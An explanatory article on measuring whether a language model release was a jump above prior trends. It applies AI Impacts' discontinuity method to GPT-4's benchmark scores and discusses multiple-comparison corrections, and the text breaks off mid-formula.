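# Counting how many metrics show a jump when judging a language model release

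## What does it mean to say that a model release was a jump?

A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that takes some measure of a technology far above the level expected from past progress. The atomic bomb is the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, people had raised the strength of explosives from roughly half that of TNT to twice that, weight for weight. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) puts the bombs of 1945 at around 4,500 times the strength of TNT.

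Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence might develop. The group is interested in old explosives because it is worried about AI. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a jump in AI would probably come sooner than forecasters expected, surprise people, and shift power on a large scale.

The question of whether a release was a jump now comes up several times a year, whenever a company releases a new language model. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes code and increasingly carries out long tasks on a computer. To compare models, developers and outside testers score each new one on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score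 is the percentage it gets right. "Metric" is a broader term for any quantity that someone tracks over time, such as a benchmark score or an index built from several benchmarks.

For each metric, the frontier score on a given date is the best score any released model had reached by then. The prior trend is a line or curve fitted to the frontier scores from before a new release. The release is a jump on that metric if its score beats the prior trend by more than a stated threshold.

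One release has many metrics, though, and they often disagree. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release, citing a "large increase in capabilities". A month later the newsletter analysis *How good is Mythos?* compared the model with the prior trend on the benchmarks that had enough public data:

| Metric | What it covers | Months ahead of prior trend |
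|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real bugs in open-source software | about 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro | the same kind of task, with newer and better-checked problems | about 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level academic questions | about 1.2 |
| CyberGym | triggering known software vulnerabilities | about 0 |
| CTI-REALM | writing rules that detect cyberattacks | about 0 |
| OSWorld | operating a desktop computer | about 0 |
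| Anthropic's own index | a combined score from many benchmarks | 5 to 7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated) | a combined score from many benchmarks | about 1 |

There is reason to doubt the ten-month figure. OpenAI had found at least 16.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems to be faulty, which would put the highest fair score near 84%, yet Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Scores on that benchmark had also barely moved for almost a year, so any real rise would look large against the trend. Without that row, the estimates still range from zero to seven months. In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, added another estimate. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead of trend. The May analysis had pooled a smaller set and put it less than one month ahead.

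### Measuring a jump in years

A gain of ten points on one benchmark and a gain of ten points on another have little in common. To compare them you need a shared unit, and the unit in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is time. How many years would the prior trend have needed to produce the same gain? Subtract the years that actually passed, and what remains is the size of the discontinuity:

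$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{last score}}{\text{past yearly rate}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

AI Impacts gives this example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Because five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

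Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, catching up doesn't count as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, the formula gives zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, large if it is worth 100 or more, and substantial in either case. It excludes a development if the metric has fewer than two earlier data points, since one point can't show a rate of progress. In AI, this rules out any benchmark introduced with the model being judged.

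Two earlier points are sometimes not enough either. The UK's AI Security Institute runs The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had finished it before Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The past rate was therefore zero, and the formula divides by zero. The jump mostly disappears if you count steps instead of complete runs. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, and Mythos Preview looks slightly ahead of trend on the average number of steps.

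Estimating the past rate of progress takes the most judgment. AI Impacts averages progress between the first and last points of a chosen stretch of the data, without fitting a line through the points in between. This makes the arithmetic easy to check, but the result depends heavily on where the stretch begins. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the group may measure the rate from 1967 only. It treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. It keeps the old rate after one jump, but after two in a row it concludes that progress has sped up and starts a new trend.

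These choices can change the answer a lot. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of the usual linear or exponential trend in warship sizes, which Grace uses as a stand-in for all ships. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

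The same thing happens with AI benchmarks on a smaller scale. When AI Impacts (2020) applied its method to AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, it found 3 years of progress using the raw error rate, 4 years using the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years using its reciprocal. The two earlier contests provided too little data to show which of these three measures progresses in a straight line.

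Percentage scores nearly always have the problem that equal gains in points may not mean equal progress. Epoch AI points out that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. A common remedy is to track the odds, meaning the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fits a trend to the odds on SWE-bench Verified and finds that they grew about 5.8-fold per year between October 2024 and July 2026. At that pace, going from 50% to 85% takes about a year, and so does going from 85% to 97%.

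AI Impacts' thresholds of 10 and 100 years are a poor fit for model releases. Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark is 70% and has been rising by 25 points a year. A perfect score six months later would be only 30/25 − 0.5 = 0.7 years ahead of the trend. Measuring progress in odds leaves more room, but if the odds multiply by 5.8 each year, going from 70% to 99.9% is still only about three and a half years of progress. Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most reach this point within years or even months. Anyone who wants to call a release a jump therefore needs to state a threshold in months, because the longer thresholds would class almost every release as ordinary.

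### What "robust" adds

The formula gives a number even when the earlier points are few or scattered. The next point will then often land far from a line drawn through them, so a large gap is not very surprising. For this reason, a researcher at AI Impacts also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and called those that did "robust".

The Egyptian pyramids show the difference between a large discontinuity and a robust one. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, followed some seven thousand years in which the tallest structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres, and Grace counts it as robust. The pyramid at Meidum came next and was also a large discontinuity by the formula, but Grace does not count it as robust because the trend was unclear after Djoser. Anyone judging the model that comes out right after a surprising one faces the same difficulty.

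AI Impacts judges by eye whether a discontinuity is robust. A statistician would use a prediction interval, the range where the next score should fall with a stated probability if the trend continues. Judging by eye is cruder, but it still excludes many large discontinuities. By the 2020 update of its investigation, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends (Grace's post also gives the number as 37) and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were worth at least a century, and only 14 of the 39 were robust.

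Those 14 large robust discontinuities came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. They made up only about 1.4% of new data points. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain such discontinuities.

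### A large gain can be exactly on trend

People often call a release a "big jump" when they mean only that the new model is much better than the old one. That doesn't mean the gain was larger than the trend predicted, since the trend can predict large gains too.

The best illustration is the time horizon, a metric developed by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes half the time. By Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times that of GPT-3, and GPT-5's was 25 times that of GPT-4. Neither release was a jump on this metric, because time horizons grow exponentially and Epoch AI finds both gains consistent with the longer-term trend. A factor of 36 is about 5.2 doublings over the 33 months from mid-2020 to March 2023, and a factor of 25 is about 4.6 doublings over the 29 months to August 2025. Both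 rates are roughly one doubling every six months.

Part of the confusion comes from comparing a model with its own predecessor. The last score in the formula has to be the frontier score just before the release, whichever company's model set it. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, more than 40 points above GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020, but other models had passed GPT-3 in the years between, so GPT-4's gain over the frontier was smaller. A company that releases rarely will show larger gains over its own previous model than one that releases often, even if both improve at the same rate.

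### From many metrics to one verdict

The formula, the thresholds and the robustness check apply to one metric at a time, but whether Mythos Preview was a jump is a question about the whole model.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts an advance as a discontinuity if it pushes "some progress metric" substantially above what past progress would suggest, so a jump on any one metric is enough. Each of the ten events on AI Impacts' list had a large robust discontinuity in at least one trend, but several look quite ordinary on others. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the past trend in energy per unit of weight, but the group found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was over 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a text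 of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed the Atlantic faster by ship.

This rule is reasonable for a survey of history that aimed to find out how easily large jumps turn up. Grace also points out that one event can cause discontinuities in many trends, and that anyone can define as many similar trends as they like, so the number of events means more than the number of discontinuities. The rule works less well for a language model release, which comes with dozens of existing metrics. The more of them someone checks, the more likely it is that one will be far above its trend.

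The rules "at least one metric" and "across the board" can also give opposite answers about the same evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that earlier studies have reported significant jumps on particular tasks, but that general capabilities tend not to show large, sudden jumps. Both can be true, so whether AI progress counts as jumpy depends on the rule for combining metrics. There are four serious candidates for that rule.

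One way to judge whether a release was a jump is to choose a single important metric in advance and use only that. Another is to require jumps on a certain number or share of metrics. A third is to look at the full distribution of years of progress across all the metrics, including those on which the model was on trend or behind it. The last is to combine the benchmarks into a composite index and apply the formula once, to the index. Epoch AI tracks releases this way with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out in November 2026, against a previous high of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than the trend would have predicted, but that it was only one data point.

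## On how many benchmarks was GPT-4 a jump?

GPT-4 is a good release to try the formula on. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in March 2023 and compared it with earlier models on seven academic benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier language model | Best earlier system of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
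| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 (U-PaLM) | 75.2 (Flan-PaLM) |
| HellaSwag | choosing the sensible ending to a short passage | 95.3 | 85.5 | 84.2 (LLaMA) | 85.6 (ALUM) |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | 96.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 (PaLM) | 86.5 (ST-MoE) |
| WinoGrande | working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.1 (PaLM) | 85.1 (PaLM) |
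| HumanEval | writing short Python functions that pass tests | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 (PaLM) | 65.8 (CodeT) |
| DROP | reading comprehension that needs arithmetic | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 (PaLM) | 88.4 (QDGAT) |
| GSM-8K | school maths word problems | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 (Minerva) | 87.3 (a version of Chinchilla) |

The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, except on DROP, which gives partial credit. GPT-4 beat the best earlier language model on all seven benchmarks and scored below an older system only on DROP. The table doesn't include the dates of the earlier scores, so it can't show whether the gains were faster than usual.

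### MMLU, step by step

MMLU has the best-documented history of the seven. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it in September 2020, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, reached 67.6% in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and Google's PaLM scored 69.3% in April. In October 2022, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported 70.7% for U-PaLM, a modified PaLM. Another modified PaLM, Flan-PaLM, reached 75.2% the same month, which is the frontier score GPT-4 had to beat.

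From September 2020 to October 2022 is 25 months, so the past yearly rate is:

$$\frac{75.2 - 43.9}{25/12} \approx 15.0 \text{ points per year}$$

GPT-4 came five months after Flan-PaLM:

$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{86.4 - 75.2}{15.0} - \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.75 - 0.42 = 0.33$$

GPT-4 was about four months ahead of the prior trend on MMLU.

Other reasonable choices change the answer by a few months. If the trend starts with Gopher, the rate is steeper and GPT-4 is only 0.2 years ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question-answering datasets, and it scored 48.9%. Starting from that score puts GPT-4 0.47 years ahead. If you use U-PaLM instead of Flan-PaLM, as OpenAI did in its "best earlier language model" column, GPT-4 is 0.8 years ahead.

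The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only five earlier models. A straight line fitted through GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and Flan-PaLM predicts an MMLU score of 81.9% for March 2023, and GPT-4 scored 4.5 percentage points higher. But the 95% prediction interval runs from about 74% to 90%, and GPT-4's score falls well inside it, so its lead over the trend isn't robust.

GPT-4's jump looks much larger when compared with what people had expected. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. If you extend their forecast at the same pace, GPT-4 was almost four years early. But most of the surprise came before GPT-4, since Flan-PaLM was already two and a half years early by the same measure and Chinchilla had passed the June 2023 forecast 15 months ahead of time.

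### The other six benchmarks

The answer for the other benchmarks depends on which earlier results count. Before 2023, researchers got their best scores either by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples from the benchmark's training set, or by prompting a general model with at most a few sample questions to show the format. OpenAI tested GPT-4 by prompting, so the closest comparison is with other prompted models.

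Repeated sampling could also raise the scores of prompted models. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, asked a model to write out its reasoning 40 times and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM's score on GSM-8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. *CodeT* (2022) used a related method for programming: the model writes both solutions and tests, and the tests help to pick the best solution. This raised an OpenAI model's HumanEval score by 18.8 points to 65.8%. Flan-PaLM also used voting to reach 75.2% on MMLU. GPT-4's scores came from single answers, so counting these results makes it harder for GPT-4 to show a jump. They still belong in the record because they are the best scores anyone had got from a released model without training it on the benchmark.

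The table below applies the MMLU calculation to each benchmark. GPT-3's scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and the score for LLaMA, a model from Meta, comes from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). The first HumanEval score is for Codex-S, a version of GPT trained on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced both Codex-S and HumanEval. A negative number means GPT-4 was behind the trend.

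| Benchmark | First score | Last score before GPT-4 | Points per year | GPT-4, years ahead | Perfect score, years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9, GPT-3 (Sept 2020) | 75.2, Flan-PaLM (Oct 2022) | 15.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3, GPT-3 (May 2020) | 84.2, LLaMA (Feb 2023) | 1.8 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2, GPT-3 (May 2020) | 88.7, PaLM with voting (Apr 2022) | 18.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
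| WinoGrande | 77.7, GPT-3 (May 2020) | 85.1, PaLM (Apr 2022) | 3.9 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| HumanEval | 37.7, Codex-S (July 2021) | 65.8, CodeT (July 2022) | 28.1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| DROP | 36.5, GPT-3 (May 2020) | 70.8, PaLM (Apr 2022) | 17.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| GSM-8K | 74.4, PaLM with voting (Apr 2022) | 78.5, Minerva with voting (June 2022) | 24.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Simulated bar exam | GPT-3.5 only | GPT-3.5 only | none | not measurable | not measurable |

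GPT-4 was ahead of trend on two of the seven academic benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. It was more than one year ahead only on HellaSwag, and more than ten years ahead on none.

The last column shows how far ahead of the trend a perfect score would have been in March 2023. On ARC-Challenge, it would still have been about four months behind. On HumanEval, DROP and GSM-8K, it would have been less than a year ahead. So however capable GPT-4 was, at most three of the seven benchmarks could have passed the one-year threshold, and none could have passed the ten-year threshold.

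Among prompted models, GPT-4 made a robust jump on HellaSwag, which stands out because earlier scores had hardly moved. Prompted models gained only 4.9 points in the 33 months between GPT-3 and LLaMA, and then GPT-4 gained another 11.1 points in one month. Prompting differences don't seem to explain this. GPT-4 saw ten sample questions and LLaMA saw none, but samples had done little for earlier models. GPT-3 went from 78.9% with no samples to 79.3% with several. PaLM got 83.4% with none and 83.6% with one, according to *PaLM-E* (2023). A line fitted to the four record scores from GPT-3, Chinchilla, PaLM and LLaMA has a 95% prediction interval with an upper limit of about 91.5%, and GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

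GSM-8K's trend is the weakest because it rests on two scores that appeared about two months apart. OpenAI had also mixed some of the benchmark's training problems into GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4's score was not purely the result of prompting.

AI Impacts' method can't be applied to the bar exam, one of the best-known GPT-4 results, because it needs two earlier data points and there is only one. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-4*, reports that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Abilities that OpenAI first measured with GPT-4, such as answering questions about images, have no earlier trend for comparison.

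The formula also fails on "hindsight neglect", a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed this trend. If scores were falling, the past rate is negative, so the formula gives negative years of progress for an improvement.

### Changing the scale

Several of GPT-4's gains came near the top of a benchmark, where percentage points understate progress. For example, it got 3.7% of ARC-Challenge questions wrong, compared with 11.3% for PaLM with voting. Comparing the odds of a correct answer avoids this problem, and the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) is easiest to use because each doubling of the odds adds the same amount.

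On MMLU, the log-odds are −0.25 for GPT-3, 1.11 for Flan-PaLM and 1.85 for GPT-4. The past rate is 1.35 over 25 months, or 0.65 per year, so the calculation becomes:

$$\frac{1.85 - 1.11}{0.65} - \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.7 \text{ years}$$

This roughly doubles GPT-4's lead on MMLU. ARC-Challenge and GSM-8K switch from behind trend to ahead of it, by 0.3 and 0.1 years. WinoGrande, DROP and HumanEval stay behind, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 years. HellaSwag goes from 6.1 to 11.0 years ahead. Four benchmarks are now above zero years, and only HellaSwag is above one year or above ten. The change of scale alone makes HellaSwag a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' thresholds.

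The data from before GPT-4 don't clearly favor either scale. MMLU scores were accelerating on both, slightly less in percentage points, which is weak evidence for using points. But a trend in points can't continue for long, since the MMLU line would have reached 100% in about June 2024.

Later results favour log-odds. The log-odds line through GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM, leaving GPT-4 out, predicts an MMLU score of 94% for April 2025. OpenAI released o3 that month, and Epoch AI gives its score as 93%. On that scale, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of the trend, and later models fell back to it.

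### Changing the baseline

People who used GPT-4 in 2023 mostly compared it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. We can redo the count for that comparison by replacing each benchmark's last score with GPT-3.5's and keeping the past yearly rate from the table above. GPT-3.5 became widely known when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before GPT-4. On MMLU, GPT-4's gain of 16.4 points equals 1.09 years of progress at the past rate, and subtracting the four months leaves it 0.76 years ahead of the trend.

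With this baseline, GPT-4 is ahead on all seven benchmarks, and by more than a year on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM-8K. This is partly because GPT-3.5 wasn't at the frontier. On six of the seven benchmarks, another prompted model had already beaten it, and on GSM-8K the best earlier prompted score was more than 21 points above GPT-3.5's.

The result also depends on the date we use for GPT-3.5. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier. If we count from then, the gap between the two models is twelve months instead of four, and GPT-4's lead over the trend on MMLU shrinks to 0.09 years. GPT-4 also falls behind the trend on ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and DROP, which reduces the number of benchmarks where it is ahead from seven to four.

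OpenAI's choice of earlier language models gives another count. For HumanEval, its "best earlier language model" is PaLM, a general model that scored 26.2%. OpenAI seems to have left out models that specialised in code, such as its own Codex-S, which had scored 37.7% in 2021, nine months before PaLM appeared. GPT-4 was about two years ahead on HumanEval if you accept PaLM as the baseline, but seven months behind if you use CodeT.

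GPT-4's lead on GSM-8K depends on which earlier scores are used. OpenAI's column gives 58.8% for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained on mathematical text. Wang and colleagues give PaLM's score two months earlier as 56.5%, which puts GPT-4 1.7 years ahead of trend. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, give 58%, which makes the earlier trend almost flat and increases GPT-4's lead to more than six years. Touvron and colleagues list Minerva's score as 68.5%, which would put GPT-4 behind trend. Their table has the same figure for a smaller Minerva model with voting, so 68.5% is probably a copying error.

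ARC-Challenge is just as sensitive to prompting. PaLM scored 53.0% with no sample questions, 60.1% with one, 85.2% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 88.7% when voting was added. OpenAI's table lists 25 sample questions for GPT-4 and mentions written-out reasoning only for GSM-8K, so PaLM's 60.1% might be the fairest comparison. In that case, GPT-4 was nine years ahead of the trend rather than half a year behind it. Nine years is probably too many, since more sample questions would have helped PaLM too, but it's not obvious which PaLM score is the right one.

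Finally, including systems that researchers had fine-tuned for a particular benchmark removes the HellaSwag jump completely. OpenAI's table gives 85.6% as the best earlier score by any system, a figure already in the 2020 GPT-3 paper. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* lists a fine-tuned score of 93.9% in March 2022. AI Impacts dates an advance to the latest year it could have happened, and by that rule the frontier rose from 85.6% in May 2020 to 93.9% in March 2022. That puts GPT-4 0.7 years behind the trend, or further behind if the 93.9% score was older than March 2022.

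WinoGrande changes in the same way. The same table lists a fine-tuned score of 91.3%, above GPT-4's 87.5%, even though OpenAI gives 85.1% as the best earlier result of any kind. On DROP, GPT-4 scored lower than a fine-tuned system had by 2020.

Here are the counts for all the versions:

| Scale and baseline | Above 0 years | Above 1 year | Above 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, best earlier prompted model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
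| Log-odds, best earlier prompted model | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Points, OpenAI's "best earlier language model" | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Points, fine-tuned systems included | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Points, GPT-3.5 dated November 2022 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Points, GPT-3.5 dated March 2022 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-odds, GPT-3.5 dated November 2022 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, HellaSwag misses the ten-year threshold by about two weeks.

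The second row is probably the fairest, because it compares GPT-4 with the best earlier general models, not just OpenAI's previous one, and doesn't understate gains near 100%. The fourth row shows whether any AI system could already do the task. That matters for judging what AI can do on one task, but a system fine-tuned on HellaSwag can't also write Python functions. One of the more important things about GPT-4 was that a single prompted model matched specialised systems on many benchmarks at once, which a benchmark-by-benchmark count misses.

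MMLU is the only benchmark where GPT-4 is ahead in all seven rows, by one month to 1.2 years. On HellaSwag, it is ahead in six rows, usually by five years or more. On the other benchmarks, it is ahead in some rows and behind in others.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

All of these trends track progress over time. GPT-4 looks less surprising when progress is measured against the computing power used in training. OpenAI says it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction from models trained with 10,000 times less computing power. It also predicted the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval from models trained with 1,000 times less. So even if GPT-4 was ahead of the yearly trend in coding, it was close to OpenAI's own scaling trend. This method worked for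 only some abilities, and OpenAI gives the hindsight neglect result as an example of one that was still hard to predict.

To compare GPT-4 with both its predecessor and its successor, you need a metric on which all three models get meaningful scores. Few benchmarks qualify, because Epoch AI found that GPT-5's predecessors had already saturated most of those on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, got 99% on HumanEval. METR's time horizon is one of the few metrics that qualify, and GPT-4's 36-fold gain and GPT-5's 25-fold gain on it were both on trend.

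Progress over the same years looks very different on MMLU. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the odds of a correct answer rose about eightfold. Another eightfold rise would have taken the score to 98%, well above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for human experts. Two years after GPT-4, o3 scored 93%, which only doubled the odds. Time horizons kept growing at about the old rate, but someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that progress had slowed sharply.

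Epoch AI also compared the two generations on ordinary benchmarks, but had to use a different set for each. It picked benchmarks that people cited widely at the time and on which the older model did badly. For the step to GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two sets of competition maths problems. Both generations show large gains, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the benchmarks. A benchmark on which the older model already did well could not have shown a large gain and would not have been on the list. Epoch AI says it aimed to capture "perceived progress", and the comparison suits that aim better than it would suit a test for jumps.

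A smaller problem is that the comparison used later versions of GPT-4, one of them from April 2024, because Epoch AI had no results on those three benchmarks for the original version from March 2023. The later versions were probably better, which would make the gain to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

The seven benchmarks in OpenAI's 2023 table are now mostly of historical interest. Contextual AI, a company that builds AI tools for businesses, described HellaSwag as "basically solved" in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), published the year GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, compared with 95.6% for people.

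## How many jumps would chance alone produce?

GPT-4 showed a robust jump on one of seven academic benchmarks. How much that means depends on how many jumps an ordinary release would show by chance. Scores scatter around a trend for reasons that have little to do with a model's capability, such as the wording of a prompt or the launch date. So a model that is exactly on trend overall will still score above trend on some benchmarks and below it on others.

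Suppose an on-trend model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold for a jump on any one benchmark. The chance that it shows no jumps on 20 independent benchmarks is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false jump. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

| Benchmarks checked | False jumps expected | Chance of 1 or more | Chance of 2 or more | Chance of 4 or more |
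|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 30% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 2 | 87% | 60% | 14% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 81% | 35% |

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce four jumps in 20 benchmarks but could easily produce four in 60. A count of jumps therefore means little without the number of benchmarks checked.

Companies also release many models. If 30 on-trend models came out in a year and someone checked each on 20 benchmarks, there would be a 38% chance that at least one model showed four or more false jumps. These figures assume independent benchmarks, but real ones are correlated, which makes clusters of false jumps more common.

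### How far luck can carry a score

A threshold such as "six months ahead of trend" has no fixed error rate. On a benchmark with a smooth history, six months may be far outside the usual scatter, and on a noisy one it may be nothing special. A prediction interval takes account of both the scatter and the number of earlier scores. For a straight-line trend, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, gives the interval as the predicted score plus or minus a multiplier, $t$, times the standard error of the prediction. That standard error is:

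$$s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(d-\bar{d})^2}{D}}$$

Here $s$ measures how far the $n$ earlier frontier scores typically lie from the line. The new release's date is $d$, and $\bar{d}$ is the average date of the earlier scores. The quantity $D$ is the sum of the squared distances of the earlier dates from that average.

The 1 under the square root represents the scatter of the new score itself, which a longer history doesn't reduce. The $1/n$ reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the new date is from the middle of the data. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. It is larger when there are few points, because they give a poor estimate of the scatter.

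Only scores above the line can be jumps, so we can put the whole 5% on the upper side. With five earlier scores, the multiplier is then about 2.4.

On MMLU, the five scores before GPT-4, from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM, typically lie about 1.9 points from the line fitted to them. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, well past the middle of those models' dates, so the sum under the square root is 1 + 0.2 + 0.61 = 1.81, and the standard error of the prediction is 2.6 points. GPT-4 beat the line by 4.5 points, or 1.8 standard errors. An on-trend model would beat the line by at least that much about 9% of the time. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and would have needed 87.9% to pass the 5% test.

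On HellaSwag, GPT-4 was 11.2 points above the line, or 6.5 standard errors. Because we have to estimate the scatter from only four earlier scores, the chance of luck producing an excess that large is about 1.1%. If we knew the true scatter, the chance would be less than one in ten billion.

These percentages are approximate. Penn State's conditions for the formula include independent, normally distributed errors and a date within the range of the data. A new release always falls after that range. Frontier scores are records, which can't go down, and successive records often come from closely related models. The real intervals are probably wider, because the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line.

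### Three corrections and what they cost

The simplest remedy for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, a jump on any one of them has to be significant at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of one or more false jumps at or below 5%, whether or not the benchmarks are independent.

The table shows how many standard errors above the line a score then has to be. The last column is for 1,000 comparisons.

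| Earlier scores on the benchmark | 1 comparison | 20 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 14 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

With five earlier scores, correcting for 20 benchmarks raises the threshold for a jump from about 2.4 standard errors to about 7.5. At that threshold, GPT-4 would have needed 101% on MMLU, so even a perfect score would not have counted as a jump.

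The HellaSwag jump isn't significant after the correction either. With seven benchmarks, each has to pass at 0.71%, and chance alone would produce a jump at least as large as GPT-4's 1.1% of the time. GPT-4 would have needed to score about 98.4% to pass, well above the human score. Failing the test is only weak evidence that the jump was luck, because a test based on four earlier scores could hardly have detected any jump.

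Statisticians call this a loss of power, meaning that the test misses more real effects. Suppose a release really is six standard errors above the trend on a benchmark with five earlier scores. On MMLU, that would be about a year of progress. The uncorrected 5% test would detect the jump more than 99% of the time, but with the Bonferroni correction for 20 benchmarks, it would do so only about 42% of the time.

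In most fields, researchers can make up for this by collecting more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how much more is needed for 40 comparisons between pairs of language models. The Bonferroni correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so testers need about 2.1 times as many questions, which is feasible. But nobody can add earlier frontier scores to a year-old benchmark, and many benchmarks saturate before they have ten frontier scores.

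The Holm correction is a little more lenient. It sorts the p-values, which are the chances of getting results at least this extreme by luck, from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests, the $k$-th smallest p-value has to satisfy:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05}{m-k+1}$$

Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value that fails. The smallest p-value has to meet the same threshold as under Bonferroni, so Holm only helps once one result has passed. Even then it doesn't help much here, because with 20 benchmarks and five earlier scores on each, the tenth-best result would still need to be 6.0 standard errors above the line.

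The third correction, from Benjamini and Hochberg, controls something else, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false findings among everything the test declares a finding. To keep it at 5%, find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

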